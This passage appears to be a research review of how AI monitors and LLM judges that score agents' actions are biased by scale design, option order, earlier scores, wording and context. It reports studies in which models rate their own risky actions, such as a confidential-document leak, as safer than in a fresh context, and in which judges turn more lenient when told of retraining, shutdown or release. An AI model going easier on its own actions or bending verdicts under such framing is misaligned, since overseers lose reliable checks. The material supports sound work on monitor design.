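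The range also affected some judges much more than others. The researchers had 17 judges score the same science and mathematics answers on the 0–5 scale and on the range from 0.74 to 1.48. Scores moved by more than 10 points for 5.3% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% with GPT-5.4 and 94.0% with Llama-3.1-70B. Llama still had an 89% chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one. An operator who checked only this ranking would therefore miss the change in scores, and a threshold set on one scale would not work on the other.

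### Turning the scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, reversed the meanings of the scale's numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. Seven judges scored responses from five benchmarks of answer quality. On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back, so an excellent response should end up with a 5 either way.

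Suppose a monitor rates an attempted database deletion 4 on a five-point scale where 5 means catastrophic. If the scale is reversed so that 1 means catastrophic, the monitor should rate the same action 2, which converts back to 4. If it still gives a 4, the converted score is 2, and the gate will treat a dangerous action as a mild one. This could easily come up in practice, because many engineering teams number incidents with 1 as the worst.

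Some disagreement between the two versions is just a judge failing to repeat itself. The researchers therefore ran the normal version twice and calculated a deficit:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run

The deficit is the percentage of cases in which two normal runs give exactly the same score, minus the percentage in which a normal run and a reversed run do. On a set of summaries, reversal affected Gemma-4-31B far more than GPT-5.4, even though their normal and reversed scores matched at similar rates (80.8% and 81.9%). Gemma's two normal runs matched in 97.7% of cases and GPT-5.4's in only 86.2%, so the deficit was about 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4.

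The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and zero in the other. In 25 of them, it was more than 2 points and its confidence interval was entirely above zero. The largest deficit, 33 points, was Gemma's on the one benchmark with a ten-point scale, where exact agreement is harder. The measure treats a one-point difference in score the same as a complete reversal, so it shows how often the numbering affects a score but not by how much.

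Using agreement between two normal runs as the baseline could be unfair if reversed scales also make judges less repeatable. The researchers checked this for GPT-4o-mini on the summaries. Two normal runs agreed 90.2% of the time, two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time, and a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65.0% of the time. Averaging the two same-scale rates to set the baseline reduced the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so lower repeatability explained little of the deficit for this judge.

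Most judges had their smallest deficits when checking a summary's facts against the source text, and larger ones for broader judgments such as coherence. Safety was an exception, with the second-largest deficit of the capabilities tested on one benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit. This is a reason to be cautious about monitors, although the judges were grading chatbot responses rather than an agent's actions.

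The same subtraction would probably shrink the effects in the 13-range study, which didn't account for disagreement between repeat runs. On the four benchmarks with five-point scales, GPT-5-mini's two normal runs gave different scores in 17% to 27% of cases. The 13-range study used different tasks and prompts, so these figures can't be subtracted directly from its results, but ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the 10% shift on the familiar ranges. It doesn't explain why 7.0 was so common on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

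The researchers propose scoring each case in both directions, converting the reversed score and averaging the two. Compared with a single normal score, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons and accuracy on pairs of responses in 17 of 21. But it takes twice as many calls, and averaging two scores from the same direction also reduces noise. Among methods that used two calls, mixing directions had no consistent advantage. For example, Gemma's accuracy on one benchmark was 2.8 points higher with one score in each direction than with two normal scores, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed scores.

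Averaging removes a directional bias only if the errors in the two directions are equal and opposite. In the database example, scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, which is still too low. For a gate, it may be more useful to send a case to a person when the two scores are far apart.

### The order and names of the options

Changing how a scale is presented can change a model's scores, even when the meaning of each score stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, shuffling them, or replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. On 2,780 chatbot responses, listing the highest score first changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and Roman numerals changed 17%.

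This study did not subtract disagreement between identical runs either, but the scale-reversal study allows a rough estimate of it. On the same set of responses, GPT-4o-mini changed about 6% of its scores when the run was repeated. If GPT-4o is similarly repeatable, most of its 24% came from the order of the list.

Changing the scale sometimes improved the scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on these responses rose from 0.567 to 0.584 when the list started with 5. Letter grades raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3 on several benchmarks, but Roman numerals lowered it for Qwen3-8B on all four. The researchers recommend trying unconventional layouts, but the gains were small and depended on the model, so an operator would have to test a layout on the monitor they plan to use.

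Part of the effect comes from judges' preference for options in certain positions on the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured this by showing six judges the same five score descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position about 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last (28% and 17%), and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

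If a monitor's prompt lists "catastrophic" last, a model like Gemma might therefore overrate risk and a model like GPT-OSS-20B might underrate it. This could be one reason why monitors that share a prompt differ in how harshly they rate.

Telling the judges to ignore the order barely reduced the preference. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale cut it by about a third, the best result of the five prompt changes the researchers tried. Averaging scores from ten different orders improved agreement with human scores. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while repeating one order ten times at temperature 0 gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

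The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one reply, moving a criterion to a different place in the list typically changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 at most. Swapping the order of the risk and authorisation ratings in OpenAI's newer Codex reviewer could plausibly change both. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, which reduced halo in Sunkavalli's audit, would also avoid this problem.

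### Is there a best scale length?

The main evidence for a short scale comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers averaged each group's scores for each item, then used an intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure absolute agreement between the two sets of averages. Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but the best scale depended on the task.

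| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxic language | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summary quality | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The 0–5 and 0–100 scales differ by only 0.013 overall, and each task has 25 items, so chance could explain which scale did best on some tasks. Toxic language is the closest of these tasks to risk scoring, and the 0–5 scale led there by about 0.03.

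The poor result for 0–10 may also be due more to the students than to the models. Agreement among the six models was slightly higher on 0–10 than on the other two scales. Among the six male students, agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while among the six female students it hardly changed. The models' agreement with the men also fell much further than their agreement with the women. A few people who used the 0–10 scale inconsistently could have produced much of the difference.

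The study also doesn't show that six levels are enough, because it allowed fractions on every scale. A rater could write 3.7 out of 5, for example. A 0–5 scale with one decimal place has 51 possible scores, so a gate that accepted only whole numbers would use a much coarser scale than the one that performed best.

Other comparisons favour scales of moderate length, though they measure different things. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, moving from three points to five made scores of chatbot conversations modestly more reliable, but moving to seven did not consistently improve reliability further and sometimes reduced it. Xu and colleagues compared lists of two, three, five and nine options. Five of the six judges showed the weakest preference for certain positions when the list had three or five options. Gemma-3-27B's position preference nearly doubled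 between five options and nine, although the nine-option test used only two of the four datasets.

The judges in Gondara and colleagues' study, by contrast, ranked responses better on the longer scale. The two results are compatible, because scores that are consistently too high or too low reduce the ICC but don't change the ranking. A long scale may therefore work better for a team that only needs to rank actions for review, and a short one for a gate with a fixed threshold.

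No scale length has proved best in general, and none of these studies compared lengths for rating an agent's actions. Short scales have a practical advantage, because an operator can write and check a behavioural scale anchor for every level of a five-point scale but not for every score from 0 to 100. On a longer scale, anchors are probably most useful at the two ends and at the scores on either side of the threshold.

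## Does an earlier score in the prompt pull the next one?

A monitor's prompt may contain a score from another model or from an earlier call to the same model. This could happen when an agent retries a blocked action, or when one monitor passes a doubtful case to another. In experiments with quality judges, an earlier score often shifts the next one, even when the earlier score is random. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect, which is unrelated to scale anchors.

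*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The medians differed by 20 points and the wheel's numbers by 55, so the estimates moved about 36% as far as the anchor did.

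### A random score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether language model judges are anchored in the same way. Eight judges scored the quality of 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, five of each. GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional, so many would score near the pass mark. Each judge scored every text under three conditions:

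- **No metadata:** the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- **Revision:** the prompt added that the text was a revision.
- **Earlier score:** the prompt added that the text was a revision, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random "prior score" below the pass mark.

The texts were the same in all three conditions, so a judge that ignored the metadata would give the same average score in each. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, or 192,000 in total. The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the condition without metadata.

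| Judge | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.74 |
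| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.19 |

Scores fell clearly for five judges and barely for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable effect, and chance could explain its rise in acceptance. Claude had the largest drop but also the widest interval, because the effect varied widely between texts. Scores fell by similar amounts for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but Qwen's acceptance rate fell almost three times as much. The effect on decisions depends on how many scores start just above the pass mark.

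Among the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without metadata, 50 had lower scores in the earlier-score condition. These texts had more room to rise than texts already scoring close to 5, where random influences could look like a downward pull. Temperature made little difference.

The effect was much weaker for code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other types of text. This is mildly reassuring about monitors of coding agents, although grading a code review is a different task from judging whether a command is dangerous.

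All the random scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment could not show an upward pull. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an upward pull. A judge scored models' answers about video clips higher when the researchers put the average human score for each clip in its prompt.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score. The earlier-score prompt differed from the revision prompt in attempt number and layout as well as score. A judge might mark a text down just because it is a fourth attempt. Separating these explanations would require an otherwise identical prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

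### Does the exact number matter?

If a judge treats the earlier score as a starting point, an earlier score of 1.0 should move the next score more than one of 3.9 does. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of its score on one piece of creative writing. Without metadata, the model put 93% on "5" and 7% on "4". With an earlier score in the prompt, it put almost 100% on "4", with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

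The researchers call this a threshold-like response, meaning that the shift appears when the metadata is present and then stays about the same size. The term is unrelated to a gate's threshold. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly responded to the metadata.

The evidence for a threshold-like response is weak, even for GPT-4.1. The researchers chose this text because it showed a strong effect, and a 4.2 and a 4.8 have the same first digit. When they tested GPT-4.1 on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. A straight line fitted to those results gives a new score of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0, and 4.2 after a 3.9. The summary averaged 4.2 with no metadata, so the exact number mattered a lot for the summary.

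A number in the prompt had an even larger effect in a proofreading test by Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*. Six models looked for errors in 123 short passages after being told an exact error count for each, which was either two too high or two too low. Four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high number than when given the low one, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference between the prompts. The counts from two Gemini models changed by about 0.2 errors or less.

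The prompt presented the count as a fact, so the models may have been following instructions, as Yang acknowledges. An earlier risk score labelled as another monitor's opinion would probably have a weaker effect. The test shows that a model can supply evidence to fit a number in its prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave the count as six, it reported that error and five that did not exist.

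The earlier score can also be one the judge has just written. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the coherence and factual consistency of summaries in a single reply. The two ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings of the same qualities. This could partly explain why scoring the criteria in separate calls reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

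### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories instead of scores, using data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow content rules. This task is closer to a monitor's work than grading creative writing. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them.

When GPT-4.1 labelled those 222 samples again, it corrected 21.6% of the errors with no metadata, 23.0% when the prompt mentioned a revision, and only 11.3% when the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label. For the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to that wrong label on 17 of the 167 samples it had labelled correctly without metadata.

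When a system uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, showing the second model the first answer could therefore prevent about half of the corrections. This estimate comes from one model and one company's data, so the loss may be quite different elsewhere.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two possible remedies with GPT-4.1 on the summary. They told the judge to ignore the earlier score, or made it assess each criterion before giving a number.

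| Instruction | Average score, no metadata | Average score, earlier score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Reason step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect. Step-by-step reasoning increased it by about half, mostly by raising the score that GPT-4.1 gave without metadata. The warning stopped the exact value of the earlier score from mattering but left the overall drop in place. An operator who tested the warning only on prompts with earlier scores would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark, and might wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half the bias.

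The warning worked better on the compliance data. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 samples was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. But the model corrected fewer of the classifier's errors when it saw the wrong label (22.5%, compared with 29.7% when it didn't). An operator would need to test a warning on the monitor's own task, with and without the earlier score.

### What happens inside the model

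Researchers have looked for the source of anchoring inside language models, mostly small ones answering factual questions. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports that six small models usually gave higher probabilities to larger answers after a larger anchor. The study also measured how much the part of the prompt containing the anchor contributed to those probabilities. That contribution often didn't match the change in the answers, so the change alone doesn't show how a model processed the anchor.

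*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 estimation questions. Some prompts asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value, and others mentioned an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result. By the study's criteria, 22% to 61% of the questions showed anchoring, depending on the model.

The researchers then disrupted Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity and restored parts of it to see which ones affected the answer. The anchor mattered mainly in the early layers. The same model was anchored on 35% of the estimation questions, but Kapetanovic and colleagues found no detectable effect when it judged quality. A model's resistance to anchoring on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will resist anchoring on another.

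In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a stricter comparison. They replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so that only the number's content differed. All four models, two Qwen and two Llama, moved their answers towards the number whether it was low or high. The researchers then ranked the connections inside each model by how much they contributed to the shift. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for low numbers were also in the top 5% for high ones.

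An intervention inside a model might therefore reduce both upward and downward pulls. But the important connections were in later layers in Qwen than in Llama, so the early-layer result from Llama doesn't hold for every model. Training a base model to follow instructions also changed how important some connections were, so an operator would have to recheck such an intervention after an update. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was scoring risk.

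If anchoring begins early in a model's processing, later reasoning might correct it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, at 22% and 25%. But GPT-4o had a rate of 27% without extended reasoning, so size or training could explain much of the reasoning models' advantage. Making a model set its own standard before answering reduced the rate from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models resisted a seller's opening price better when told the seller was using it as an anchor. One also did so without being told.

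A newer paper, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), tested seven models on managerial decisions and varied how much the four reasoning models among them could think first. All seven were anchored, and more thinking did not reliably reduce the effect. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring by about 9%, which could be due to chance. Two of the seven models ran both with and without thinking, which is a better test than comparing different models. But there were only five anchoring questions, and those two models used few thinking tokens, about 120 on average for GPT-5.1. Much longer reasoning might still help, but an operator can't assume that a reasoning monitor will ignore an earlier score.

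### When an earlier score is useful evidence

Using someone else's score can be rational. If a competent examiner has given an essay a low mark, a second examiner who finds it fairly good has some reason to lower their own mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. The earlier scores in their experiment were random, but the judges had no way to detect that.

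A rational judge would still consider the value of the earlier score. A 3.9 is much weaker evidence of a bad text than a 1.0, so it is hard to defend the almost identical responses to the two in the creative writing test. The graded response to the summary is easier to defend, although the earlier score was supposedly for a previous attempt that the author had since revised.

The compliance test has a related limitation. Every label in its prompts was wrong, so it measured the harm from wrong labels but not the benefit from correct ones, and the original classifier was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the classifier's mistakes when the prompt included the wrong labels. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 also made 52 mistakes on the samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. If including the correct labels had fixed at least 23 of those without causing new mistakes,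 showing the classifier's labels would not have reduced overall accuracy.

The stronger objection to showing a monitor an earlier score is that software can combine the two scores instead. The operator can set the weights using cases with known outcomes, whereas the monitor usually has no record of how reliable earlier scores have been.

### A two-stage monitor

Suppose a cheap model, the screener, scores every action from 0 to 100. Software approves actions below 40, blocks those at 80 or above and sends the rest to a stronger model, the reviewer. The software then blocks the action if the reviewer's score is 80 or above and approves it otherwise. Developers already write prompts that show one model's answer to another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a prompt for toxic comments that gives the judge an existing prediction of "safe" or "unsafe", with a warning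 that it may be incorrect.

The calculation below assumes that risk scores respond to an earlier score roughly as quality scores do, which is an inference. Let *s* be the screener's score, *b* the score that the reviewer would give without seeing it, and *w* the weight that the reviewer gives to *s*:

reviewer's score = (1 − *w*) × *b* + *w* × *s*

A weight of 0.3 is close to the 0.27 that GPT-4.1 showed on the summary. Suppose an action deserves an 85, but the screener gives it a 60. The reviewer would score it 85 on average without seeing the 60, and 77.5 (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60) after seeing it. If the reviewer's own errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 10, the gate would approve the action 31% of the time when the reviewer doesn't see the 60 and 64% of the time when it does.

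The reviewer's scores also become less independent. If the two models' own errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the errors in their final scores is:

*r* = [*w* + (1 − *w*)ρ] ÷ √[*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ]

If the two models' errors are otherwise independent, showing the reviewer the screener's score raises the correlation from 0 to 0.39 when the reviewer gives that score a weight of 0.3. Separate models usually share some errors, though. The average correlation between pairs of judges in Kohli's panel was also 0.39, and the same weight would raise that to 0.66. Hossain and colleagues point out that classical methods of combining raters' answers assume that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Such a method would overstate how much the reviewer's score adds.

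Seeing the screener's score can still make the reviewer more accurate. If the two models' errors are independent and each has an SD of 10 across all the actions they score, the SD of the reviewer's errors falls to 7.6, because its score now combines its own estimate with the screener's. Averaging two independent scores in software lowers the SD further, to 7.1. If the software instead averages the screener's score with that of a reviewer that has seen it, the SD is 7.4, because the screener's score counts twice.

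The operator also gets less warning from disagreement between the models. Suppose the screener and reviewer both score a random sample of actions, and a person checks any case where their scores differ by more than 20 points. With independent errors and an SD of 10, the person would check about 16% of cases if the reviewer did not see the screener's score, but only 4% if it did. The models would appear to agree much more, although neither would be better at judging risk.

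A model's rationale may not reveal that an earlier score influenced its rating. Preiss and Yang, cited in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), found that giving a model a score when it reviews a research paper changes the evidence in its review. A monitor anchored to an earlier score could likewise write a convincing account of why an action is safe.

The direction of the pull depends on which cases reach the reviewer. In this design, every score it sees is below 80, so the pull on a dangerous action is usually downwards. If the reviewer rechecked only blocked actions, every score it saw would be 80 or above, and it would probably clear fewer false alarms. If the reviewer's response to earlier scores were threshold-like, its own scores might all shift by a similar amount. GPT-4.1's average drop in the quality test, 0.41 points out of 5, would be about 8 points on a 100-point scale. An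 operator could correct a constant shift by recalibrating with the earlier scores in the prompt, but this would not correct a pull that varies with each score.

The simplest safeguard is to leave the screener's score out of the reviewer's prompt and combine the two scores afterwards. The screener can still pass on evidence, such as a command it flagged, although its choice of evidence could also influence the reviewer.

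Removing earlier material doesn't guarantee a better review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the conversation that had produced the work. The F1 for finding known errors was 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that chance could explain. The fresh session removed the whole conversation, including signs of who had written the work, and the test did not involve an earlier score. The direct test for a monitor is to score the same actions with the screener's score hidden, shown, or replaced by a random one, then count how many decisions change.

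## What else in the prompt moves a score when it should not?

An earlier score can shift a rating, and so can the wording of the instructions, the style of the text under review, or a hint about who took the action. One test, called invariance, covers all of these by checking that the score stays the same when a change to the prompt does not affect the true risk. Context that does not affect the true risk is called irrelevant context.

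Adding a version number to the safety policy in a monitor's prompt clearly should not change the score for deleting a database, because the deletion is exactly as dangerous as before. Whether the score should change when the prompt names the model that wrote the deletion script is more debatable. The script does the same damage whoever wrote it, but a monitor may not be able to work out everything a long script does. If the named model makes a lot of mistakes, its name is some evidence about this script.

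In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran the test on judges that read a written policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They allowed for ordinary noise much as the scale-reversal study did, by subtracting the share of verdicts that change between identical runs, which leaves the share of excess changes.

Adding version tags, timestamps and similar details to the policy changed 2.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Both figures appear to include random variation between runs. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, on a somewhat different set of cases, so this variation probably explains more than half of its 10.5%. But most of the changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", which suggests that the extra details also made the judges a little harsher.

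### Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

Developers often ask a coding agent to write a patch and then ask the same agent, in the same conversation, whether the patch is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this layout can make a model rate its own actions as less risky. They tested ten models and compared three ways of asking for a rating:

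- **New context:** the user's message in a fresh conversation contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Every model rated some kinds of action more favourably when the conversation implied that the action was its own, although not every model did so on every task. The models rated risk or correctness from 0 to 10. The actions were patches for real software problems, patches with a security flaw that the researchers had induced, and decisions about using a computer, such as how to respond to a phishing email or whether to forward a confidential document.

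The clearest test of accuracy used patches for real software problems, because each project's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout, so the share of working and failing pairs rated in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively.

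Discrimination fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so subtracting a constant would not restore it.

The risk ratings could not be checked objectively in the same way, but some of the shifts were too large to be harmless. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the monitor's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 in a new context and 0 in the conversation where it had apparently sent them. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

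Telling a model who wrote the action had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers kept the action in a new context and changed only whether they attributed it to the model itself or to another AI, the model's average ratings usually differed by no more than 0.5 points. The bias seems to come mainly from where the action appears in the conversation.

The effect of presenting an action as the monitor's own work also depends on whether the monitor really produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the layouts that presented them as Sonnet's own work. That comparison involves two different monitors, but in tests of many pairs of models, scores also shifted most when a model rated its own output.

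Developers usually test a monitor on a saved set of actions that people or other models wrote, so the test can miss this problem. The monitor might have an AUROC of 0.99 on that set but 0.89 on its own patches once it is in use. A threshold chosen from the test would then let through more bad patches than the developer expected.

Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, since ratings still shifted on a set of computer-use scenarios that the researchers wrote in advance. The results for essays are harder to interpret. The paper's text reports that models more often favoured essays presented as their own, but its ranking labels seven of the ten models as more critical of those essays, so the signs in the ranking may be reversed.

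The fix is to copy the action and the relevant record into a new context and ask for the rating there. This costs more, because the monitor can't reuse the computation the provider has stored for the agent's conversation. The first Codex gate already worked roughly this way. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

These tasks were short and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how much a new context would help in long sessions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found almost no gain from reviewing work in a fresh session. A new context also would not correct mistakes the model would make about an action regardless of who took it.

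### Stated authorship and stated consequences

Newer models do change their scores when the prompt says who produced the work, at least when they judge quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of 20 story elements from 1 to 7. Models had chosen each set from the same list of 200 elements, so the sets did not reveal any model's writing style. The prompt described each set as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false.

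Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as their own. Who had actually chosen the set made no detectable difference. In a second test, on research proposals, the same kind of label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

These results conflict less with Khullar and colleagues' than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and a shift of 0.2 is about 2% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues' limit of 0.5 points is 5% of their scale. If labels shift risk scores by similar proportions, which is an inference, a score would move by 2 to 7 points out of 100. That would matter only for actions that score close to the threshold.

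Whether an authorship label raises or lowers scores depends on the judge. Compared with no label, GPT-5.5 scored sets 0.34 points lower when the label credited another model, but it did not raise the scores of sets labelled as its own. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to sets labelled as its own and left the others almost unchanged. Telling a monitor that another AI took an action could therefore make some monitors harsher and barely affect others.

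When the sets had no labels, Chae and colleagues found no overall favouritism. Their analysis adjusted for the quality of the sets and each judge's harshness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The result fits the advice to use a new context, although a list of story elements gives a judge few clues for recognising its own choices.

A prompt can also include the consequences of the verdict, which don't affect whether a response is harmful. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight judges 1,520 chatbot responses to label safe or unsafe. In some runs they added one of three short notes to the judge's instructions, saying that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

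The judges mostly became more lenient, especially on borderline responses. On the HarmBench benchmark, all three notes lowered the share of borderline responses that each judge called unsafe. The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a version of DeepSeek-R1 saw the note mentioning release to millions of users, although such a wide release is a reason to be stricter. On the WildGuard benchmark, judgments of borderline responses shifted in both directions.

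The typical effect may be smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but averaging the paper's detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. The DeepSeek-R1 judge also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its shifts will be random sampling noise.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning for signs that the note had influenced it and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included "production" and "consequence", ordinary words that would likely appear somewhere in thousands of explanations of harmful content anyway, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work.

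### Twelve wordings of one safety prompt

Rewording a judge's instructions can change the results more than any of these notes did. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Each prompt asked the judge either to check each claim in a response separately or to give one overall assessment, and either gave it the role of an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The judge then labelled six models' responses to 400 harmful requests as harmful or not harmful.

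The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% with one prompt to 37.5% with another, a gap of 24.2 percentage points. Changing only the wording within one combination moved the share by up to 20.1 points. For five of the six models, the third wording gave the highest rate in all four combinations, which looks like a consistent change in harshness rather than random variation.

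Most of the effect came from copyright cases, which made up a quarter of the set. The share of them labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, and the copyright cases could account for up to 9.9 of those 12 points. Small differences in prompt wording probably matter most where the definition of harm leaves room for interpretation, as it does for a close paraphrase of a protected text.

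The study can't show which wording is right, because it had no human labels. No one independently confirmed that the prompts meant the same thing, either. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, required three annotators to agree that each of their rewrites preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated.

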